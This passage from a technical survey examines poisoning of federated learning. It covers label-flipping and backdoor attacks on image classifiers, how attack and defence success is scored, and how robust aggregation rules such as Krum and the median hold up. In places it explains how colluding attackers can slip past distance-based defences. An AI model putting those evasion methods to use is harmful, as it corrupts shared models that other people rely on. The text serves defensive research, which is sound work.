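$$\text{TAI} = \frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{accuracy without attack}} + \text{ASR},$$

and a defence by its targeted defence robustness (TDR),

$$\text{TDR} = \frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{accuracy without attack}} + 1 - \text{ASR}.$$

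A higher score is better for the attacker in the first formula and for the defender in the second. Attack B in the invented example has a TAI of $75/80 + 0.52 = 1.46$. Attack A scores 0.97, which is lower than the unattacked model's 1.02. The first term rewards an attacker for preserving accuracy, so TAI makes sense only for targeted attacks, which Zhang and colleagues designed it for.

TAI also favours backdoors over source-class flips. A backdoor can in principle reach an ASR of 100% without reducing accuracy, which gives a TAI of 2. A completely successful flip of dogs to cats would lower the invented model's accuracy to 72%, so its TAI could be at most 1.9.

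For defences, the sum can hide opposite weaknesses. Krum is a defence that keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, while FLAME groups similar updates, limits their size and adds noise. Averaged over Zhang and colleagues' targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, Krum had 61.8% accuracy and 9.0% ASR, and FLAME had 67.8% accuracy and 17.9% ASR. The average accuracy across defences without an attack was 71.2%. With that figure as the denominator for both, the scores are

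$$\text{Krum: } \frac{61.8}{71.2} + 1 - 0.090 = 1.78, \qquad \text{FLAME: } \frac{67.8}{71.2} + 1 - 0.179 = 1.77.$$

Attacks succeeded on twice the share of images under FLAME as under Krum, but Krum reduced accuracy by six more points. Someone sorting holiday photographs would probably prefer FLAME for its accuracy, while someone running a face-recognition lock might prefer Krum for its resistance to attack. The sum rates the two defenses as equal because it gives a point of ASR the same weight as a point of relative accuracy, but nothing about the two harms justifies equal weights.

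If the denominator is the accuracy of the same defence without an attack, the score does not measure how much the defence itself lowers accuracy. A defence that always lowered accuracy to 50% and blocked every attack would then get a perfect score of 2.

### Scores for detecting attackers

Some defences exclude suspicious clients altogether, and researchers score those decisions separately:

$$\text{detection recall} = \frac{\text{attackers excluded}}{\text{all attackers}}, \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{\text{honest clients excluded}}{\text{all honest clients}}.$$

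If 8 of 20 clients are attackers and a defence excludes 6 of them along with 3 of the 12 honest clients, its detection recall is 75% and its false-positive rate is 25%. Both rates are necessary because a defence that excluded every client would have perfect recall.

Rahman and colleagues calculate the two rates from the final round and count a client as excluded if the server gives it zero weight. A defence that detects the attackers in round 90 of 100 therefore scores the same as one that detects them in round 5, even though its model has trained on poisoned updates for much longer. The rates don't apply to aggregation rules such as the median, which limit every client's influence without excluding any clients.

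### Which round, and which run?

The global model changes every round, so each of these scores does too. The final score is a natural choice because it describes the finished model, but it depends heavily on who took part in the last round. In Tolpegin and colleagues' dog-to-cat experiments, the final recall of dogs averaged 57.5% when the last round included at least one attacker and 73.1% when it included none. With their default of 10% attackers, about 42% of rounds include at least one, so two runs of the same experiment can end about 15 points apart because different participants were drawn for the last round.

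Averaging over several rounds reduces this noise. Rahman and colleagues average accuracy and ASR over the last ten rounds because single rounds fluctuated by several points when the class mixes were very uneven. Such averaging assumes that training has stabilized. In Perifanis and Pavlidis's experiment with five malicious clients, the backdoor's ASR was still climbing, from 27.31% in round 40 to 31.27% in round 50. An average over those rounds would have been lower than the last value, and both would probably have understated the ASR after longer training.

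Accuracy also varies between whole runs. Each run starts from a seed, a number that determines the program's random choices, such as the initial parameters or the division of images among clients. Rahman and colleagues tested Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several updates, on CIFAR-10 with classes divided unevenly among clients. Over three seeds, its mean accuracy was 60.8%, with a standard deviation of 15.8 points. The standard error of that mean is $15.8/\sqrt{3}$, or about 9 points, so a difference of a few points between Multi-Krum and another defence could easily be due to chance. With evenly divided data, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

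*When Does Trust Help?* shows that results from only a few seeds can be misleading. Its three-seed pilot found a large, statistically significant gap in one comparison, but the gap did not hold with six seeds. In another setting, the extra seeds raised one defence's average ASR from 36% to 48%, so the three new runs must have averaged about 60%. These results come from network traffic, but small samples can mislead in the same way with images.

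Scores for a single class are also computed from fewer images, so they have a larger sampling error. For a share $p$ of $n$ images, this error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is about 1.6 points for an ASR of 50% on 1,000 dog images and about 0.4 points for an accuracy of 75% on 10,000 images. A difference of about one point between two ASRs is therefore usually too small to be meaningful.

### Stability and the cost to accuracy

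*Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* included an early measure of stability, the coefficient of variation of source recall during training, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. This measure is hard to interpret when recall is low, because the same standard deviation of 5 percentage points gives 0.07 when mean recall is 70% but 0.5 when it is 10%.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, keep the mean and the spread apart. If $L$ is the set of rounds in the last tenth of training, their two scores for backdoors are in essence

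$$\mu = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{t \in L} \text{ASR}_t, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{t \in L} (\text{ASR}_t - \mu)^2}.$$

They call $\sigma$ a variance, although it is a standard deviation, and their printed sums cover one more round than the number they divide by. They also report the mean and spread of accuracy over the same rounds. For untargeted attacks, they replace the attack success rate (ASR) with the difference in accuracy between a normally trained model and a poisoned one in the same round.

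Chen and colleagues argue that learning a backdoor often conflicts with learning the main task, so both attack success rate (ASR) and accuracy fluctuate, and a high ASR in one round may not last. On CIFAR-10 and other datasets they tested, some backdoors had a high ASR on average, but it varied widely from round to round. A distributed backdoor, in which several clients each insert one piece of the trigger, reached a high average ASR on a dataset of shopping records, but accuracy on ordinary inputs collapsed at the same setting, which an operator would probably notice. They conclude that researchers should always report effectiveness, stability and loss of accuracy together.

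The peak ASR nearly always exaggerates what an attack can sustain, because it is the highest of many fluctuating values. The case against the final-round ASR is weaker. Chen and colleagues claim that it systematically overstates the risk, but an arbitrary last round is about as likely to fall on a dip as on a spike. They also found that attacks were less reliable under realistic conditions, with randomly picked attackers and uneven clients, than under the usual idealised ones. They used averaged scores in both settings, so the choice of score doesn't explain the difference.

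An attack whose success fluctuates can still be dangerous. If the server might release the model after any of the last rounds, $\mu$ estimates the attacker's average success, and a large $\sigma$ means some of those releases would be much more harmful than average. An untargeted attacker may even want this instability, since users can't rely on a model whose accuracy fluctuates. Chen and colleagues published results only for backdoors, so they haven't yet shown whether the untargeted versions of their scores change the ranking of attacks.

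## How much damage does each attack do without a defence?

Plain averaging is the baseline in poisoning research, and most federated-learning software uses it too. Chen and colleagues listed 14 platforms from companies and universities, and only three (IBM FL, Alibaba's FedScope and Flower) offer an aggregation rule meant to resist poisoning. Experiments without a defence therefore use a realistic server, though it is more doubtful that their number of attackers is realistic.

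### Flipping one class

Tolpegin and colleagues made the most detailed early measurements of a source-class flip in 2020. They divided the training images evenly among 50 clients and ran 200 rounds. In each round, 5 randomly chosen clients trained for one epoch. They repeated most experiments ten times and averaged the results. They used CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST rather than MNIST. Fashion-MNIST's greyscale images are the same size as MNIST's but show ten types of clothing, which are harder to tell apart than digits.

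On CIFAR-10, an unpoisoned model recognised about 69% of dogs. A single client relabelling its dogs as cats (2% of all clients) made no difference. Dog recall fell by about 3 percentage points with 4% attackers, 8 with 10%, 25 with 20% and 50 with 30%. With 40% attackers, the model recognised no dogs, although overall accuracy had fallen by only about 4 points. The damage grew faster than the number of attackers, and tripling their share from 10% to 30% multiplied the loss in dog recall by about six.

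The 8-point loss at 10% is a rough figure, since another table in the same paper gives 6.1 points. That table also shows that the attack barely affects other classes. Across the three CIFAR-10 flips that Tolpegin and colleagues tried, the recalls of the eight classes not involved changed by at most 0.34 points in total.

The three flips differ in how often the unpoisoned model already made the mistake that the attacker wanted:

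| Flip on CIFAR-10 | Mistakes without an attack, per 1,000 images | Recall lost at 10% attackers | At 30% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane to bird | 16 | 10.2 points | 48.3 | 70.5 |
| Automobile to truck | 56 | 6.0 points | 36.3 | 54.7 |
| Dog to cat | 200 | 7.9 points | 49.5 | 69.2 |

Tolpegin and colleagues found no pattern of the most confused pair being the easiest to flip. Dogs and cats are the most confused pair, and many dogs already lie close to the boundary with cats, but airplanes lost more recall than dogs for most of the attacker shares tested. Tolpegin and colleagues concluded that an attacker may find it hard to identify the most vulnerable pair.

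Airplanes look more vulnerable partly because the loss is measured in points. Dogs started with a recall of only about 69% and lost all of it. Airplanes started higher, so some were probably still classified correctly after a loss of 70.5 points. At 10% attackers, the paper's second table gives practically equal losses for the three flips (6.3, 6.2 and 6.1 points). Existing confusion between two classes therefore seems to be a poor guide to how well a flip will work, and the evidence that rarely confused pairs are more vulnerable is weak.

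Results on Fashion-MNIST were more erratic. Relabelling trousers as dresses reduced trouser recall by 2.4 points with 20% attackers but by 40.3 points with 30%. Relabelling coats as shirts reduced coat recall by 29.2 points with 20% attackers and 28.7 with 30%. Even averages over ten runs are this uneven, so a single run is weak evidence of how strong a flip is. The main cause of the unevenness is probably the random choice of clients.

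### Why the damage comes and goes

The earlier figure of 58% for rounds without an attacker, with 5 attackers among 50 clients and 5 clients drawn per round, comes from counting the possible draws:

$$\frac{\binom{45}{5}}{\binom{50}{5}} = \frac{1{,}221{,}759}{2{,}118{,}760} \approx 0.58.$$

The same calculation for other numbers of attackers gives the two middle columns below. The last column repeats the measured losses for the dog-to-cat flip.

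| Attackers among 50 clients | Rounds without an attacker | Rounds with an attacker majority | Dog recall lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0% | 0 points |
| 2 | 81% | 0% | 3.2 |
| 5 | 58% | 0.5% | 7.9 |
| 10 | 31% | 5% | 25.4 |
| 15 | 15% | 15% | 49.5 |
| 20 | 7% | 31% | 69.2 |
| 25 | 3% | 50% | 69.2 |

The model recovers in rounds without attackers. Tolpegin and colleagues compared consecutive rounds and found that recall could fall by 40 to 60 points when a round contained three or four more attackers than the one before, and rose by a similar amount when it contained three or four fewer. This recovery is expected because a model that has just learned to classify dogs as cats has a large loss on correctly labelled dogs, so honest clients make large corrections.

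The damage therefore depends heavily on when the attackers take part. In one experiment, they took part only in the first 75 rounds. Source recall fell while they were active but recovered soon afterwards, and the final model was about as good as one trained without an attack. A few CIFAR-10 runs needed another 50 to 100 rounds to catch up. In another experiment, the attackers joined only from round 75 onwards, and final source recall on CIFAR-10 was about 10 points lower than without them.

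Whether the last round included an attacker was enough to change dog recall by about 16 points, and the effect was larger for some kinds of clothing. For coats relabelled as shirts, final recall averaged 51.5% when the last round included an attacker and 89.6% when it didn't. Averaged over the three label flips on each dataset, an attacker in the last round lowered source-class recall by 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 24 on Fashion-MNIST.

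An attacker can also try to be chosen more often. Phones may have to be charging and on Wi-Fi before they can train, as Google required for its Gboard keyboard, so many honest phones are unavailable during the day. An attacker who keeps devices plugged in all day would get more than their share of the places in each round. Tolpegin and colleagues simulated this from round 75 onwards by giving each place to an attacker with a probability of 60% to 90%. When at least 10% of all clients were malicious, the higher probabilities lowered source recall by more than 20 points, averaged over the remaining 125 rounds. With only one or two malicious clients, the extra availability made little difference because they could fill only one or two of the five places.

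The model stops recovering between rounds when enough clients are attackers. At 40% attackers, dog recall averaged zero over ten runs, so every run must have ended at or near zero. Attackers would be expected to outnumber honest clients in the last round of only about three of those runs, so they could keep the model from relearning dogs even when they were a minority in the round.

### Flipping every class

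Rahman and colleagues give more recent results for an attack that swaps neighbouring labels in pairs across all ten classes. Their CIFAR-10 experiments used 20 clients and 100 rounds, and their MNIST experiments used 100 clients and 200 rounds. All clients normally took part in every round. With 40% of clients attacking and undefended averaging, final accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 42.1% when the clients held the same mix of classes and 44.2% when the mixes were moderately uneven. The corresponding MNIST figures were 49.6% and 49.8%.

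Smaller attacks did much less damage. The next table lists results for CIFAR-10 with moderately uneven class mixes, ordered by the approximate share of all training labels that were false. The shares are approximate because clients held between 1,244 and 4,835 images each.

| Attackers | Labels each attacker flips | False labels overall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | all | about 10% | 74.3% |
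| 40% | a quarter | about 10% | 73.6% |
| 40% | half | about 20% | 71.9% |
| 30% | all | about 30% | 61.0% |
| 40% | all | about 40% | 44.2% |

Accuracy barely changes until about a fifth of the labels are false, then falls steeply. When 10% of clients were attackers, undefended averaging did as well as a defence that found every attacker (74.3% against 74.1%), so the attack did little or no damage. The two rows with 10% false labels are also close, so at that level it doesn't seem to matter much whether a few clients flip all their labels or many clients flip some of theirs. The table shows the shape of the decline only roughly, because the 20% row comes from a different kind of attacker than the rows below it.

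The swap lowers overall accuracy far more than a source-class flip does. With 40% attackers on CIFAR-10, the swap lowered it by roughly 30 points and the dog-to-cat flip by 4. But the flip did more damage to the class it targeted, lowering recall on dogs by 69 points, while the swap lowered each class's recall by about 30 points on average. One reason may be that a one-way flip moves the boundary between two similar classes, whereas the false labels in a two-way swap partly cancel out. The experiments also differ in their networks, in how long clients train and in how many take part per round, so the gap between 69 and 30 doesn't isolate the effect of one-way against two-way flipping.

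The evidence also conflicts on which dataset is more vulnerable. Tolpegin and colleagues found CIFAR-10 more vulnerable than Fashion-MNIST, which is easier to classify. With 30% attackers, recall was 19.7% for dogs in CIFAR-10 and 58.2% for coats in Fashion-MNIST. Under the swap, however, MNIST lost more accuracy than CIFAR-10. MNIST accuracy was 98.7% with a defence that removed every attacker, about 49 points higher than without a defence. Nguyen and colleagues also describe MNIST as highly sensitive to clients with wrong labels, even though its digits are easy to tell apart.

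### Where the majority-label prediction fails

If the server could pool all the data, a fixed label flip should make the model predict the false label only when more than half of a class's labels are false. Accuracy hardly changed with 10% or 20% false labels, as expected, but the results with 30% and 40% don't fit this prediction. At 30%, accuracy was about 13 points lower than at 10%, even though true labels outnumbered false ones by more than two to one.

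With 40% attackers and an even split, the model trained on MNIST chose the true label and the swapped label about equally often, which ambiguous images can't explain. In effect, it could recognise the pair a digit belonged to, such as 0 and 1, but not which of the two it was. The model would produce these numbers if it got about half of the zeros and half of the ones wrong, or if it labelled every zero and every one as "0". Recall for each class would distinguish these two failures, but Rahman and colleagues report scores averaged over all ten classes.

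Rahman and colleagues also ran the CIFAR-10 attack with a random half of the clients in each round. Attackers would have outnumbered honest clients in about 8% of rounds, but accuracy was 46.1%, slightly higher than when all clients took part. Unlucky draws of clients therefore don't seem to be the cause.

The paper does not test why averaging does so much worse than predicted, so any explanation is conjecture. The attackers' larger loss on their flipped labels could explain why the model moves away from the correct answers. It does not explain why the model would settle at giving both labels the same probability, because at that point honest clients and attackers have the same loss and there are more honest clients.

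Nor does averaging by itself produce a tie. Suppose that after local training an honest client's model scores the true label higher than the swapped one by a margin $M$, and an attacker's model scores it lower by the same margin. If scores depended linearly on the parameters, the averaged model's margin would be

$$0.6M - 0.4M = 0.2M,$$

and the true label would still win on every image. In a real network the scores are not linear in the parameters, so averaging may instead blur the distinction between the paired digits. That seems the likelier cause. Repeating the experiment with a single training step per client per round would be a good test, since averaging would then amount to ordinary training on the pooled data, and the majority should win again.

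### Are such attacker shares realistic?

All the serious damage above came from attacks in which at least 10% of clients were malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in 2021 that no real attacker could control that large a share of a system with thousands to billions of devices. They put the practical limit at 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into each device. Earlier work on untargeted attacks had assumed 20% to 50%.

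The paper's main argument is the cost of controlling so many phones. Gboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million phones. At the paper's price of about $25 for a cheap phone, buying them would cost more than $6 billion. The attacker could instead hijack other people's phones, but would have to avoid detection by security software, and could probably earn more by using the phones for bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's maker might reach a double-digit share, but could probably also control the server, which the usual threat model assumes is honest.

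Shejwalkar and colleagues then tested smaller shares of attackers. They divided CIFAR-10 among 1,000 clients with 50 images each, so a share of 0.1% was a single client. That client lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1%, but only by training on 50,000 falsely labelled images, as many as all 1,000 clients held together. To build such large sets, the attackers pooled their images, added copies with random noise and flipped all the labels. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters that is the closest of their datasets to MNIST, a 0.1% share lowered accuracy by between 2 and 5 points, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses.

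A phone couldn't process that much data in one round. When the researchers limited each attacker to 100 times the average client's data, the loss of accuracy was negligible even with 10% of clients attacking. They therefore recommend capping each client's data as a simple defence. Rahman and colleagues later also found hardly any loss of accuracy when 10% of clients flipped every class.

The robustness comes mainly from the small number of attackers. Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute it to client sampling, because a server that draws a few dozen clients from thousands will pick no attacker in most rounds. Sampling does help by giving the model undisturbed rounds in which to recover. But drawing fewer clients also gives each attacker more weight in the average when it does appear. Over many rounds the two effects cancel, and the attackers' average weight equals their share of all clients.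 In the paper's tests, the number of clients per round had no noticeable effect on data poisoning.

Their scoring also favours the defender. They compared the highest accuracy reached in any round with and without the attack, so an attacked model whose accuracy repeatedly drops and recovers can score well on one good round, even if many other rounds were much worse. Overall accuracy can also hide damage to a single class. Tolpegin and colleagues' dog-to-cat flip at 10% would have counted as negligible by this score. This second problem matters much less at 0.1%, because a single malicious client in 50 (2%) had no measurable effect even on dogs.

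The argument from cost applies to phones, but federated learning also connects small groups of organisations, such as banks or hospitals, where one dishonest member among ten makes up 10% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues report that data poisoning is completely ineffective in this setting too, but they assume that the false data comes from the organisations' customers or patients. They consider it unlikely that an organisation would itself be compromised, since its members sign contracts and maintain their software professionally. Their experiments don't test this judgement about incentives. Experiments with 20 or 50 clients are much closer to this setting than to a network of phones.

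### What sampling rules out

In March 2026, Chen and colleagues took up the same question with a less strict standard. They treat shares of 1% to 10% as practical, up to a hundred times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for data poisoning. They object mainly to papers that place a fixed number of attackers in every round. They calculate that if a server draws 10 of 100 clients, an attacker would have to control at least 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting four or more into a given round. This figure treats the ten draws as independent. The exact number is 69, because the server can't draw the same client twice, but the difference doesn't affect their argument.

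The calculation is a good reason to distrust results that rely on four attackers in every round, but it doesn't show that an attacker needs 69 clients to do harm. In the dog-to-cat experiments, 5 attackers among 50 clients lowered recall even though most rounds included none of them.

Chen and colleagues ran their own tests with 100 clients, drew 10 at random per round, and gave the clients uneven data, computing power and connections. They trained for 2,000 rounds on CIFAR-10. With at most 10% attackers, several backdoors still had high average success on CIFAR-10 and two text datasets. On hospital records, one backdoor that uses rare inputs remained effective, while three others were much weaker. Success didn't reliably rise with more attackers, and sometimes fell.

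These results show that a small share can be enough for some backdoors to work, at least on images and text. They don't show how damaging label flipping is at the same shares. Chen and colleagues included label flipping in their software but published results only for backdoors. Some of those backdoor attacks also manipulate the model update.

### Counting labels instead of clients

The share of malicious clients may be the wrong number to look at. When every client holds the same mix of classes, 10% of the clients hold 10% of the dogs, so it doesn't matter which one a paper reports. When the mixes differ, the two can be far apart. Perifanis and Pavlidis showed this in October 2026 with their sketch classifier, in which malicious clients relabelled circles as donuts:

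| Malicious clients (of 10) | Share of circles relabelled | Circles classified as donuts | Backdoor success with the same clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 64.3% | 12.6% | 21.9% |
| 5 | 21.4% | 0.6% | 31.3% |
| 10 | 100% | 97.8% | 54.7% |

Label flipping by five malicious clients had no effect, even though they had half of the weight in the average, because they happened to hold few of the circles. In another run, three malicious clients held most of the circles and did have an effect. The backdoor's success rose with the total number of images carrying the trigger, regardless of who held the circles. With the backdoor, the same five clients got almost a third of the triggered images misclassified. This fits the earlier argument that honest clients' labels can counteract flipped labels but not a backdoor.

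Unlike the MNIST results, these results fit the majority-label prediction when fewer than half of the labels are false. Above half, the prediction overestimates the attack's effect. With 64.3% of circles relabelled, the model should have classified nearly all circles as donuts, but it did so for only 12.6%. Training may have been too short, since this figure was still rising when training stopped after 50 rounds. The model was also highly accurate at the start, and most of the test circles had been in its original training data.

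Perifanis and Pavlidis trained only the last layer of the network. The scores are then linear in the parameters being averaged, so the blurring suggested for MNIST can't happen. The honest majority held in this case, but this is only weak support for the conjecture, because the experiment consists of single runs on simple sketches and differs from the MNIST experiments in many other ways.

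## How do median-based and distance-based aggregation rules handle each attack?

Robust aggregation replaces the server's average with a rule that a minority of unusual updates cannot move far. The best-known rules date from 2017 to 2019, and *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) still lists them among the main defences. The median, trimmed mean and geometric median use a middle value. Krum and Multi-Krum measure distances between whole updates and keep the updates that lie close together. Bulyan combines both ideas.

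In this section, $n$ is the number of updates in a round, $f$ is the number of those updates sent by attackers, and $d$ is the number of model parameters.

### Median and trimmed mean

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that treat every parameter separately. For parameter $j$, the coordinate-wise median is the middle one of the changes that the clients report:

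$$g_j = \mathrm{med}\{\Delta_{1,j}, \dots, \Delta_{n,j}\}.$$

The trimmed mean drops a fraction $\beta$ of the values at each end and averages the rest:

$$g_j = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)n} \sum_{k \in U_j} \Delta_{k,j},$$

where $U_j$ is the set of clients whose values for that parameter remain.

Suppose three honest clients report 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 for one parameter, and two attackers report -1.0 and -1.2. The mean is 0.16, so the attackers have cancelled most of the honest change. The median is 0.9. Trimming one value at each end removes 1.1 and -1.2, but the other attacker's value remains and pulls the trimmed mean down to 0.3. Yin and colleagues require $\beta$, the fraction trimmed from each end, to be at least the attacker share. That share is 40% here, so the server would have to trim two values at each end, which leaves only the median. The server therefore needs an upper limit on the number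 of attackers to use the trimmed mean safely, but not to use the median.

The honest clients' median is 1.0, so the attackers have still moved the result by 0.1. They would have moved it just as far by reporting -1,000 each or 0.8 each, so they gain nothing from extreme values and don't need them to get the full effect.

### The geometric median

Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, proposed RFA, which treats each update as a single point and looks for the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

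$$z^\star = \arg\min_z \sum_{k} a_k \|z - \Delta_k\|.$$

Here $a_k$ is the client's weight in the ordinary average. The mean minimises squared distances instead, so an update ten times as far away pulls ten times as hard on the mean but no harder on the geometric median.

No simple formula gives $z^\star$, so the server approaches it in steps. Starting from a first guess, it repeatedly takes a weighted average in which distant updates count for less:

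$$z^{(r+1)} = \frac{\sum_k v_k \Delta_k}{\sum_k v_k}, \qquad v_k = \frac{a_k}{\max(\varepsilon, \|z^{(r)} - \Delta_k\|)}.$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. *FedSECA* (2024), which compares RFA with other rules, uses three such steps.

Every step is a weighted average, so the server can compute it with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals the combined result but hides each client's update. Pillutla and colleagues estimate that this takes about three times as much communication as plain averaging. Their method assumes that clients follow the aggregation protocol honestly, as data poisoners do.

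### Krum and Multi-Krum

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, first considered choosing the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Two colluding attackers can defeat this rule. One sends an update far from all the others, which moves the average away from the honest updates, and the other sends an update near that average, which the rule then selects.

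Krum avoids this by ignoring distant updates. Each update $i$ gets a score, the sum of its squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|^2.$$

The server uses the update with the lowest score as the global update and discards the rest. An attacker has at most $f-1$ accomplices, so some of its neighbours must be honest whenever $n > 2f+2$.

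Suppose a model has two parameters, one that affects every class and one that mainly separates dogs from cats. If two clients are attackers, the example needs at least seven clients in total. With seven, each client's score covers its three nearest neighbours. The attackers either flip the labels in every class, which reverses the changes to both parameters, or relabel only dogs as cats, which slightly reduces the change to the second parameter.

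| Client | Update | Score, all-class flip | Score, single-pair flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest A | (1.0, 1.0) | **0.18** | 0.14 |
| Honest B | (1.2, 0.9) | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Honest C | (0.9, 1.2) | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Honest D | (0.8, 0.8) | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Honest E | (1.1, 1.3) | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Attacker 1 | (-1.0, -1.0) or (1.0, 0.8) | 14.53 | **0.09** |
| Attacker 2 | (-1.2, -0.9) or (1.0, 0.7) | 15.39 | 0.14 |

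In the all-class flip, Krum selects A, which has the lowest score. A's nearest neighbours are B, C and D, at squared distances of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.08. Each attacker has one other attacker close by, but its other two neighbours are distant honest clients. In the single-pair flip, Krum selects the first attacker, which lies in the middle of the group, at squared distances of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.04 from its neighbours.

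Krum keeps only one update, so it makes little use of the honest clients' work. Multi-Krum instead averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. Blanchard and colleagues proved a guarantee for a slower version that runs Krum, removes the selected update and repeats, but they left open whether scoring the updates only once would also be safe. Nine years later, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof that it is, in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. Practitioners had by then long preferred Multi-Krum to Krum.

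The rules give these results for the seven updates, with two values trimmed at each end and $m=5$. The honest clients' average is (1.00, 1.04).

| Rule | All-class flip | Single-pair flip |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (0.40, 0.47) | (1.00, 0.96) |
| Coordinate-wise median | (0.90, 0.90) | (1.00, 0.90) |
| Trimmed mean | (0.90, 0.90) | (1.00, 0.90) |
| Geometric median | (0.94, 0.97) | (1.00, 0.96) |
| Krum | (1.00, 1.00) | (1.00, 0.80) |
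| Multi-Krum | (1.00, 1.04) | (1.00, 0.84) |

When the attackers flip every class, Multi-Krum recovers the honest clients' average exactly. When they flip one pair of classes, it keeps both attackers and discards C and E, the two honest clients with the largest values for the second parameter. In the second case, plain averaging does better than Krum or Multi-Krum. The numbers are invented to show that this can happen, so they aren't evidence of how often it does.

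### Bulyan, and how many attackers each rule tolerates

A distance combines the differences across all parameters into one number, so many small differences can produce the same distance as one large one. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) describes an attack that exploits this weakness. If honest clients typically differ by $\sigma$ on each of $d$ parameters, their updates lie about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ apart. An attacker could shift a single parameter by that amount without its update being unusually far from the others. In a network with 1.7 million parameters, that shift would be about 1,300 times the typical difference between honest clients on that parameter.

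The paper's remedy, Bulyan, first runs Krum repeatedly to select $n-2f$ updates. Then, for each parameter, it averages the $n-4f$ selected values closest to their median. With 11 clients and 2 attackers, it selects 7 updates and averages 3 values per parameter. An attacker who gets through the first stage still can't move any single parameter far from the honest values. The drawback is that Bulyan needs at least $4f+3$ updates.

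| Rule | Condition | Attackers tolerated among 50 updates | Among 5 updates | Main work for the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | $f < n/2$ | 24 | 2 | sort $n$ values for each parameter |
| Trimmed mean | attacker share at most $\beta$, and $\beta < 1/2$ | 24 | 2 | the same |
| RFA | attackers hold under half the total weight | 24 | 2 | a few weighted averages |
| Krum | $n > 2f+2$ | 23 | 1 | distances between all pairs of updates |
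| Multi-Krum, scored once | $n > 2f$ and $m \le n-f$ | 24 | 2 | the same |
| Bulyan | $n \ge 4f+3$ | 11 | 0 | distances, then a median for each parameter |

The RFA figures assume equal weights. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) extends Krum's guarantee to any $f$ below $n/2$ by excluding the $f$ most distant updates from each score instead of the $f+1$ most distant.

These limits apply to the clients sampled in each round, not to the whole population. If a server draws 5 clients from 50 and 5 of the 50 are attackers, about 7% of rounds include two or more attackers, which is more than the original Krum can tolerate. With only five updates, Bulyan has no guarantee against even one attacker.

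Krum's running time grows as $n^2(d + \log n)$. With 50 clients, the server computes 1,225 distances per round, each over all $d$ parameters. This is manageable, but it becomes slow when thousands of clients report together. Sorting and selecting are also awkward to combine with cryptography. Lesaignoux and colleagues wanted outsiders to be able to check that the server had followed its aggregation rule. They designed a simpler filter because proving this for the median or Krum takes a lot of computation at the scale of a full model.

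### What the guarantees promise

Most of these guarantees limit how far the attackers can move the aggregate from the honest clients' average. Bareilles and colleagues measure this with a robustness coefficient. If $S$ is the set of honest clients and $F$ is the output of the rule, then

$$\kappa^\star = \sup \frac{\|F - \bar\Delta_S\|^2}{\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{k \in S}\|\Delta_k - \bar\Delta_S\|^2},$$

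where the supremum covers every possible set of updates and every choice of honest clients. The numerator is the squared error of the rule, and the denominator is the honest clients' own average squared distance from their mean. A coefficient of 4 means that the attackers can move the result by up to two honest spreads.

With 10 attackers among 50 clients, Krum's coefficient is between 1.5 and 7.8 by their formulas, so its worst error is between 1.2 and 2.8 honest spreads. For Multi-Krum averaging 40 updates, the worst error is between 1.2 and 2.1 honest spreads. No rule can have a coefficient below $f/(n-2f)$, because the server doesn't know which clients are honest. In this example that minimum is one third, which corresponds to an error of nearly 0.6 honest spreads. A single-pair flip that moves the average by less than this error could succeed without violating any rule's guarantee.

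The bound for the geometric median is similar in kind. If the attackers hold a share $\theta$ of the weight, then for any reference point $z$,

$$\|z^\star - z\| \le \frac{2(1-\theta)}{1-2\theta} \max_{k \in S} \|\Delta_k - z\|.$$

The factor in front is 2.25 for 10% attackers and 6 for 40%.

Yin and colleagues proved something that sounds stronger, namely that the final model's error shrinks as clients hold more data. But their theorem for the median requires

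$$\text{attacker share} + \sqrt{\frac{d \log(\cdots)}{n(1 - \text{attacker share})}} + \cdots < \frac{1}{2},$$

which can hold only if there are several times more clients than parameters. Even a simple linear classifier for MNIST has 7,850 parameters, and they tested theirs with 40 clients, so the theorem doesn't cover their own experiment. The trimmed mean's theorem has no such condition, but its error bound grows in proportion to $d$. Under weaker assumptions about the data, the error of both rules must grow with $\sqrt{d}$ in the worst case, as *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out.

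Blanchard and colleagues also guarantee that the update Krum selects will, on average, point the same way as the true gradient (the direction in which a small step changes the loss fastest), but only while honest updates agree closely. With 10 attackers among 50 clients, the spread of honest updates must be less than about a twentieth of the gradient's length. As training approaches a good model, the gradient shrinks and this condition fails, so their convergence theorem guarantees only that the model reaches a region where the loss is almost flat. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that keeps the aggregate within the permitted distance of the honest average but makes it point the opposite way.

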